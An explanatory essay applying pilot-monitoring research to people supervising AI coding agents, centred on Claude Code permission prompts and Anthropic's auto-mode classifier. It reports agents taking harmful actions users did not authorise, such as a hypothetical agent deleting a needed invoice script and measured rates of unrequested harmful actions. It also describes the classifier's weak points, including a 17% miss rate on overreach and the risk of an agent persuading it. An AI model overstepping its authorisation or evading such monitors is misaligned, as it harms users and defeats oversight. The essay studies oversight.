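# Lessons from airline pilot monitoring research for human supervision of autonomous AI agents

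## Pilots who monitor an autopilot and people who supervise an AI agent

Pilot monitoring means checking that the aircraft is doing what the crew intended, and speaking up or taking over when it is not. Automation now does most of the steering on an airliner, so pilots spend most of a flight monitoring. For decades, researchers have studied how well pilots do this, both in simulators and on scheduled flights.

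Programmers and office workers have recently taken on a comparable job, supervising AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a command line, files or a browser. The supervisor, who is often also the user, has to notice and correct what the agent does wrong. The first measurements of how well people do this date only from 2026, so it matters in practice whether the older research on pilots applies to them.

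### The cockpit in cruise and on approach

An airliner has two pilots at the controls, a captain and a first officer. Their roles in flight are separate from these ranks. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the roles in its guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022). At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any departure from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. Before dealing with a distraction, the pilot flying should hand over the aircraft aloud, and the other pilot should accept aloud. The pilot monitoring also has other work. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) mentions handling the radio, keeping the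 flight log, and operating the landing gear and flaps when the pilot flying asks.

The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets engine power. Both can take instructions from the flight management computer, where the pilots enter the route as a series of waypoints. Pilots can let the autopilot follow that route, or they can dial a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb into a panel in front of them.

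The autopilot mode is the rule the automation is following at a given moment, such as holding an altitude or tracking the stored route. Each pilot has a primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's attitude, speed, altitude and heading, and a navigation display, which shows the route as a map. Pilots read the mode from a short text label, usually in a strip called the flight mode annunciator at the top of the primary flight display. According to the reference article *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, training programmes teach pilots to check this strip after pressing a button, to make sure the system is doing what they wanted.

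The labels are small but can matter a great deal. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft, gives the example of heading mode, in which the autopilot ignores the stored route and holds the chosen heading until the fuel runs out. Nothing has failed, so a pilot who thinks the aircraft is following the route has to discover the mistake from the label, the map or a question from an air traffic controller. Modes also change without a button press. For example, when a climbing aircraft reaches the altitude the pilots selected, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude.

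In cruise, the aircraft is level, the autopilot follows the route, and for long stretches every check shows that nothing has changed. Sumwalt and colleagues treat cruise as a time of low workload, when pilots can brief the coming approach and, on long flights, take turns at monitoring.

Pilots' tasks come close together during the approach. The aircraft has to slow down while descending, which is difficult because descending tends to increase its speed. Controllers issue new headings, altitudes and speeds, and sometimes a different runway. Each change requires another entry on the panel or the computer, and often a new mode. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), a joint effort by airlines, manufacturers, government agencies and pilots' unions, divides what pilots monitor into the flight path, the aircraft's other systems, operational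 matters such as weather and loading, and the other pilot.

Procedures give monitoring some structure. They require callouts, which are short spoken statements made at set points, such as "one thousand to go" before a target altitude. In cross-checking, one person verifies the actions of another person or of the automation, as when the pilot monitoring reads a new route entry before the pilot flying activates it. Pilots say they have trapped an error when they catch and correct it before it has consequences. If the pilot flying drifts off the path, the FAA guidance is for the pilot monitoring to state the deviation, then suggest a correction, and finally announce "I have control" and take over.

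Monitoring depends on knowing what should be happening. The FAA describes it as comparing the actual flight path with the expected one, so a pilot with no clear expectation has nothing to compare the instruments with.

### An AI agent at work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes how an agent gets from goal to result. The user states a goal in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan. Software around the model then carries out the steps through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a file or load a web page. The results go back to the model, and the plan may change as errors turn up. The process ends with an output, such as a set of edited files, and a log of the actions that led to it.

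Passi and Singh point out that users give an agent discretion as well as work, because the agent also works out how to do the task. An autopilot in heading mode holds the heading the pilot has set, whereas an agent told to "tidy up" has to work out what counts as tidy.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove unused code from a software project and check that everything still works. The agent finds eleven files that no other file refers to, deletes them, runs the project's automated tests and writes a short summary. The tests pass. Ten of the files were unused, but the eleventh was a script that a separate scheduling system runs on the last night of each month to send out invoices, and no test covers it. Deleting it caused a silent failure, a fault that triggers no alarm, error message or failed test, so someone must look for it.

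The programmer had three chances to catch the mistake. The first was before the deletion, if the agent was set up to show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person's approval before the agent takes an action. The prompt would have contained a delete command and eleven file names. The second was during the work, when the programmer could have read the log as it grew and stopped the agent if something looked wrong. The third was afterwards, when the programmer could have reviewed the list of changes before adding them to the shared copy. Passi and Singh divide supervision slightly differently. They count approval stops as part of real-time monitoring, and use "steering" for the limits and instructions that a user sets before the agent starts, such as keeping it out of certain folders.

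Approving an agent's actions, watching a live log and reviewing the work afterwards are all hard to do well. Approval prompts may arrive by the dozen, most of them for harmless steps. This can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after many have been harmless. Someone watching a live log has to work out what matters while the agent is still acting. Reviewing afterwards allows more time, but the damage may already be done. Although a programmer can usually restore a deleted file from the repository's history, some actions, such as sending an invoice, can't be undone.

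A person can hold any of these positions and still have little power over the outcome. Oversight is nominal when someone is assigned to supervise and a record is kept, but that person has no practical ability to catch or stop failures. Passi and Singh give the example of a pause button, which does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

### Why a watcher misses something

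If the programmer saw the prompt with the eleven file names and approved it, the lapse could have several explanations, which writers on automation often conflate.

The programmer's attention may have faded. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. The same programmer would have done better in the first ten minutes than in the third hour, even with a new agent that nobody trusted yet.

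Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. After an agent has completed forty clean-ups without a fault, a programmer may barely glance at the forty-first, even when wide awake. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

Or the programmer may have been rested and suspicious and read every file name, but not known that the scheduler used that script. Similarly, a pilot can look directly at the mode label and misjudge what the aircraft will do next. The Flight Safety Foundation lists pilots' inadequate mental models of autopilot modes as a barrier to effective monitoring, separately from the general limits of human attention.

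The distinction between these causes matters because they have different remedies. Shorter shifts help with fading attention, but someone who does not know what a script is for needs a more informative prompt or better knowledge of the system. The causes are easy to confuse, and Sumwalt and colleagues mention two of them together when they write, drawing on an airline industry document, that serious errors are rare and that this can lead to boredom and complacency.

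A pilot may also miss a mode change for a more ordinary reason, such as talking on the radio. In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, a NASA presentation on pilot training, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) list interruptions, high workload and mind-wandering among the obstacles to monitoring. They also distinguish monitoring from vigilance, because the work does not typically require sustained attention to a single source. This is a reason to be careful with laboratory findings on vigilance, since the people in those experiments typically had one display to watch and nothing else to do.

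### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why automation makes monitoring hard. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

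Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, but after a long spell of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Takeover usually requires more skill than normal operation because something has gone wrong. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had built up under manual control, which later generations would not have.

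Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Those who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly can't prepare this way and has to act on very little information.

Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic alarms must therefore do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. She also argued that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what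 they are.

The most serious difficulty Bainbridge describes is understanding the computer's decisions. Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The person therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no sound basis even for that, and she called the task impossible.

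Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for the fault keeps the readings steady until it can no longer do so, and the operator sees no trend until the process is out of control. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The agent in the repository failed without an obvious sign, since its tests passed and its summary was tidy. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

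Bainbridge's argument is strong, but she based it on other people's experiments and on observations of industrial plants, not on measurements of her own. The half-hour limit is probably too simple for a cockpit, where pilots move between many sources of information and tasks. She also accepted automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Unlike an aircraft in flight, an AI agent can often be stopped, and its supervisor may have hours to review its work.

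Later authors have mostly found that Bainbridge's argument still applies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that the ironies remained even though the machines had become faster and more reliable. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, warn that increasingly automated aircraft can add to the burden of monitoring. Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, extend Bainbridge's points to AI, covering vigilance, takeover, loss of skill and misplaced trust, though largely by extrapolation. Their title casts the AI as the helper, but when an agent works alone for an hour, the roles are closer to reversed because the person does the monitoring.

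Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to think that people watching an agent will miss things, but it includes no estimate of how often, no ranking of the causes and little evidence on what helps. Aviation researchers have measured some of this, including how often pilots miss a required callout, whether they notice an unexpected mode change and how many errors a second pilot catches. Findings that come from the limits of human attention should also apply to people supervising AI agents, but those that depend on how autopilots behave, or on two trained pilots working side by side, may not.

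## Missed altitude calls in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured how often experienced airline pilots miss a routine part of monitoring, and recorded what the pilots were doing and thinking around the time of each miss. They had in mind accidents such as the 2013 crash at San Francisco, where none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had become dangerously slow, although the airspeed was in plain view.

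### Sixteen pilots with nine callouts each

Sixteen active 747-400 pilots took part, seven captains and nine first officers, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew a full-motion simulator of the kind airlines use for training and testing. A qualified 747 pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and did whatever the participant asked, but volunteered no help. Another expert played the air traffic controller.

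As pilot monitoring, each participant had to make the standard altitude callouts as the aircraft descended to nine assigned altitudes. The researchers chose this task because pilots do it on every flight and because airline training departments treat it as a sign of how well someone monitors in general. Lapses in altitude awareness have also contributed to many incidents and accidents.

The nine callouts came in three flight segments, two arrivals and one approach, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. On an arrival, the aircraft follows a published procedure that lists its altitudes in advance. As soon as the pilot monitoring has called one altitude, they become responsible for calling the next, so they get almost no break. On the approach, in busy airspace near the airport, the controller gives altitude instructions as traffic requires. The approach was therefore less predictable, but it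 gave the pilots more breaks because no callout was due between the end of one descent and the next instruction.

About every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind the pilots asked the participant whether their thoughts at that moment were about the flight or something else. This method, called a thought probe, relies on honest answers, but earlier studies found that the answers correlate well with physiological signs of mind wandering. At each probe, and whenever a callout was due, the experimenter also noted whether the participant was busy with something other than monitoring, such as talking to the controller or operating the aircraft's systems.

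### A quarter of the callouts missed

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%). Fifteen of the sixteen missed at least one, so a few weak performers cannot account for the result.

The textbook explanation would be the vigilance decrement. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) reports a typical laboratory test of it. Thirty-two students each played a factory inspector for 50 minutes, looking at a new image every three seconds. One image in twenty showed a faulty part, with one dot slightly too far from the centre, and the students caught significantly fewer of these as the session went on.

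Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think watching uses up mental effort faster than people can restore it, while others think monotony makes people mindless. Grier and colleagues gave another 32 students a version designed to encourage mindlessness, in which the students pressed a key for every good part and did nothing for a faulty one. Detection fell in this version too, though less steeply. Both groups rated the work as very demanding, which counts against the idea that they had stopped trying. However, they gave these ratings after the session, so the ratings can't show where anyone's attention was when a particular fault appeared.

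In laboratory tests, most of the decline usually comes within the first 15 minutes, so at least some of it should have appeared in the 747 segments. But the pilots did about as well on the last of each segment's three callouts as on the first.

Casner and Schooler think the pilots avoided the decline because they never watched for long without interruption. At 69 of 311 probes (22%), they were doing something other than monitoring. This fits the NASA view that monitoring a flight differs from vigilance, but the other work also led pilots to miss callouts. They made 11 of 26 callouts (42%) when they were busy as one came due, compared with 93 of 113 (82%) when they had nothing else to do.

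The pilots also did not seem to fit their other work around the callouts. They were busy at 19% of the moments when a callout was due, close to the 22% for the whole flight. They may have had little choice, since a pilot cannot easily postpone a call from a controller. The busy moments were not randomly assigned and may have been harder in other ways. Still, the gap in missed callouts between busy and other moments is large, and earlier experiments had found that even a brief diversion often makes people forget something they meant to do.

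### Wandering thoughts on arrival and approach

The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight at 114 of 318 probes (36%). The rate was 10% when they were busy with other tasks and 43% when they were not. Other tasks therefore kept the pilots' minds on the flight but made them more likely to miss a callout.

To connect these thoughts with the misses, the researchers compared each callout with the next probe after it. The probe before a callout did not predict success, perhaps because the question itself reminded pilots of their job. The results differed between the two phases of flight:

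| Thoughts at the next probe | Callouts made on arrival | Callouts made on approach |
|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| About something else | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Mind wandering was associated with more missed altitude calls on arrivals but fewer on the approach. Casner and Schooler attribute this difference to pilots letting their minds wander at convenient times when there are any, and at inconvenient times otherwise. On the approach, 32 of 38 reports of off-task thoughts came during a pause between callouts, compared with 29 of 75 on arrivals.

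The evidence that pilots chose when to daydream is weaker than these figures suggest. Pauses made up most of the approach, with 81 of its 110 probes (74%, though the paper prints 84%) coming during a pause, so a pilot who daydreamed at random would also have daydreamed mostly during pauses. Over both phases, pilots reported off-task thoughts at 43% of probes during pauses and at about 30% when a callout was coming up. That difference is statistically significant but modest.

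The results are also hard to interpret because the probe came after the callout. A pilot who has just made a callout and has nothing due may relax, which would explain the approach result without any planning. The arrival result is easier to interpret as wandering thoughts causing misses, but it depends on what pilots said they were thinking up to two minutes later.

The researchers matched the 35 misses to possible causes. Nine coincided with the pilot being busy, eight with off-task thoughts, and six with both. The researchers attributed none to attention fading over time. The other twelve had no identified cause, though a pilot doing mental arithmetic would not have looked busy, and a short daydream could easily have gone undetected between two probes.

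How often pilots' minds wandered also depended on their role. Each participant flew two further arrivals as pilot flying. With as much automated as possible, both pilots were in effect watching the automation, yet participants reported off-task thoughts at 21% of probes as pilot flying and 41% as pilot monitoring. As pilot monitoring, their minds wandered about equally often whether their colleague was using the automation or flying by hand, even though hand flying is harder and leaves more room for error. Being in charge of the aircraft seems to have kept them more attentive than the risk of a colleague's mistake did.

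*What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers that helps explain when pilots' thoughts drift. Eighteen pilots flew a simulated 747 arrival into New York, using as much automation as they liked. Each pilot reported eight times whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another part of the flight, or something unrelated. With more automation, they thought less about the immediate task and more about what lay ahead, which is one of the benefits automation is meant to bring.

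Pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 21% of probes when they were on course to meet an altitude and speed restriction, and at 7% when they were about to miss one. They almost never reported them while operating the automation's controls. Unrelated thoughts were not more common with the higher level of automation.

### What short, observed flights leave out

A 16.5-minute simulator segment can't show much about how well pilots monitor in the sixth hour of an ocean crossing. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) used longer sessions, in which 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles for about 50 minutes at a time. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of their reports in the first ten minutes, 33% in the third ten minutes, 38% in the fourth and 47% in the fifth. Most of the increase therefore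 came after the first 30 minutes, by which time a 747 segment would have ended.

An experimenter sat behind the pilots and kept asking about their thoughts, which probably made them more careful than on an ordinary flight. But the researchers' pilot never spoke up about a missed altitude, as a real colleague sometimes would have. The 25% miss rate therefore measures individual pilots under these conditions, and airline crews could do better or worse.

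Missing a callout is also different from missing a fault. Pilots expect to make callouts, and a pilot who says nothing may still have seen the altitude. The test included no automation faults, so the study cannot show how often pilots would notice one.

### Automation that fails at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people notice when automation fails. Forty participants flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while automation monitored a set of gauges.

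*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes an experiment with this design and 24 adults aged 19 to 43. In every ten-minute block, a pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre 16 times. Usually the automation caught the problem, a red light came on and the pointer returned within four seconds. When the automation missed it, the failure was silent. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

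In each block, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for one group of participants and nine (56.25%) for another. For a third group, it switched between these rates every ten minutes. The researchers asked everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. From the second block onwards, people with the changeable automation caught significantly more of its failures, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80%. Detection stayed low among people whose automation performed at a constant rate. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-rate group improved but still did not catch up with the others.

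The two constant groups did equally badly, which surprised the researchers. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were no more alert to them than people whose automation missed two. If complacency came simply from a good record, the less reliable automation should have kept people on their guard. The researchers thought that people form a view of a system early on and stop questioning it if nothing changes.

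The effect occurred only when participants also had other work to do. When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The position of the gauges mattered less. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a follow-up that moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where people still missed failures when reliability was constant.

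"Complacency" may not be the right word for this. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on other tasks, so participants were partly following instructions when they checked the gauges less often. Gouraud and colleagues note that complacency can be a strategy for getting the best overall result from several tasks. The automation was also very unreliable by aviation standards. Even the better version missed one malfunction in eight, whereas *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who supervise automation, mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. People may well check such systems even less, but this experiment did not test that.

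Complacency also seems separate from mind wandering. In the drone study, each volunteer supervised one autopilot that made the wrong choice in 7% of trials and another that did so in 40%. They trusted the worse one less, but their minds wandered about as often with both.

### When a person watching an agent should miss things

These findings lead to different expectations about when someone supervising a reliable AI agent will miss a mistake:

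| Cause | When misses should be more common |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Late in a long, unbroken watch, whatever the agent's record |
| Interruption | Whenever the supervisor is doing something else at the moment that matters, early or late |
| Mind wandering | In quiet periods when the work is going well, possibly from the first few minutes if the supervisor knows the job |
| Complacency | After a run of consistent performance, when the supervisor has other work to do |

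A supervisor who has just come back from a break, and whose agent has completed forty jobs without a fault, can help distinguish fading attention from complacency. The supervisor should catch the next mistake if the problem is fading attention, but may well miss it if the problem is complacency. Many ordinary situations do not separate the two. For example, a decline in detection over a long series of permission prompts could have either cause, because the supervisor's time on watch and the number of harmless prompts rise together.

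Complacency could be especially troublesome when an agent gets slightly worse without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used a decision aid whose reliability fell by 5% or 10%, or stayed the same. People were more likely to report a problem when the loss was larger and when they had used the aid for longer. But they were less likely to report a small loss when the aid was initially 90% reliable than when it was 75% reliable. A programmer could similarly miss a small decline in a trusted agent's reliability after an update.

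The remedies can also conflict. Giving a supervisor other work while the agent runs should reduce daydreaming, since the 747 pilots' thoughts rarely wandered when they were busy. But busy pilots missed more than half of their callouts, and people neglected the gauges only when they had other tasks. Removing the other work might solve those problems, but it would leave the supervisor with long quiet periods in which their thoughts could wander.

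## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, by default it asked for a person's approval before editing a file or running most commands. Anthropic has published how often people approved these requests and has tested how they respond when a command is dangerous. These are some of the largest datasets on people supervising an AI agent, though most of the figures come from the company that sells it.

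### What the user sees

An example permission prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, yes without being asked again about this kind of command, yes with a switch to the automatic checking described below, or no. The second answer saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project. Commands that only read or search files mostly run without a prompt.

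Users may not be able to tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and links 31 of them to uninformative prompts. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in general. Prompts for file edits often preview the changes, but most approval prompts show only a one-line command.

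### An approval rate of 97%

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to approval fatigue. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The increase does not show that people became less careful, because the approval rate covers only the prompts that still appeared, and those may have changed. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

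A high approval rate does not prove that people are not reading the prompts, because a careful reader should approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 are harmless. Anthropic therefore compares prompts with plans, which Claude Code can present for a whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

This comparison shows that users do not approve everything, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent works, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is often visible in a plan but rarely in a one-line command, so users could read plans and commands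 with equal care and still reject far more plans.

Developers' accounts suggest that many prompts get little attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

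Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers much more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

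### One dangerous command among routine ones

Planting a command that people should refuse gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a dedicated test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

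The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
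| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that required approval from both auto mode and a tester would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worse on the commands where a second check was most needed. Six cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from this difference, but they don't suggest that human review made up for auto mode's misses.

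Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change.

This decline is steep, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept blocking commands at their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, and still approved the other 874 or so.

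### Tiredness, habit and low stakes

"Approval fatigue" usually refers to something closer to habit than to tiredness. Anthropic's design cannot separate the two, because a tester who has answered 50 prompts has also been working longer than one who has answered fewer. An experiment could separate them by giving two groups an hour of similar work, one with 20 prompts and the other with 60, and planting the dangerous command at the end. The group with 60 prompts should do worse if habit is the cause, while the groups should do about equally badly if the cause is tiredness.

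The decline may also partly reflect differences between the testers who saw the dangerous command early and those who saw it late, since each tester saw only one. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. Only testers who got through more than fifty prompts could see it after the fiftieth, and people who click quickly probably get through more prompts. The late group could therefore have done worse even if nobody's attention changed during the session.

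The 747 pilots showed no such decline, but their flight segments were short. Repetition also strengthens a pilot's correct response, because pilots make a callout at every assigned altitude, whereas it gets a tester used to answering yes, which is wrong for the one prompt that requires a no.

This makes habit a plausible explanation for the difference, but fading attention could produce the same pattern. Some of the students had to hold back from pressing a key when a part was faulty, much as a tester has to hold back from approving. They also got worse over time, even though faulty parts kept appearing.

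The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and they could reasonably assume that a test environment contained nothing valuable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People might well have caught more than 13.6% on a real project.

However, low stakes are probably not the whole explanation, because people in another simulation did much better with nothing at stake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. In one condition, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went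 beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time.

The two percentages measure different things, because approving a lounge pass, unlike approving a destructive command, is partly a matter of taste. But the differences between the studies suggest why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, and the session was short. Yan's participants only had to judge the actions, while Anthropic's testers had coding work to do. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people also did worse when they had other tasks.

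Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode the default. Using an outside vendor and not telling the testers the purpose reduces some kinds of bias. But Anthropic's account does not list the dangerous commands. The choice of commands matters because auto mode is designed to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should do especially well on commands that are clearly dangerous.

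The software developer Simon Willison responded in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

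These weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands, because the gap between 143 and 937 is so large. The 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate of how often programmers catch a dangerous command in their own work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used an AI model to grade how much harm each one contained. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These users had something at stake, and the results support the experiment's findings. But they had chosen their own settings, and those who used manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

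### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without any check. Anthropic allows these edits because programmers can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands that could change something, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same information again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

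The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

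Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

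The classifier might also have allowed the agent to delete the invoice script in the earlier example, since neither the request nor the delete command showed that the file was still in use.

Whether auto mode makes work safer depends on what it replaces. Anthropic wrote in the engineering post that for someone who carefully approves every action manually, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August experiment compares auto mode with how people actually answered prompts, and most of them approved the dangerous command.

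On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users could still choose manual approval, which initially remained the default for large organisations. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This leaves people to review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, with less everyday practice at judging commands. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants.

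### Approving less and interrupting more

Many experienced users had already stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with its agents. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were requests for approval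 or confirmation.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as "some form of active monitoring". On this view, good supervisors need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every step. The experiment with planted commands supports part of this argument, because people who stop reading prompts may lose little protection.

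The figures are also consistent with complacency. Users who turn on automatic approval can no longer refuse prompts, so interrupting is one of the few ways they can still stop the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run uninterrupted.

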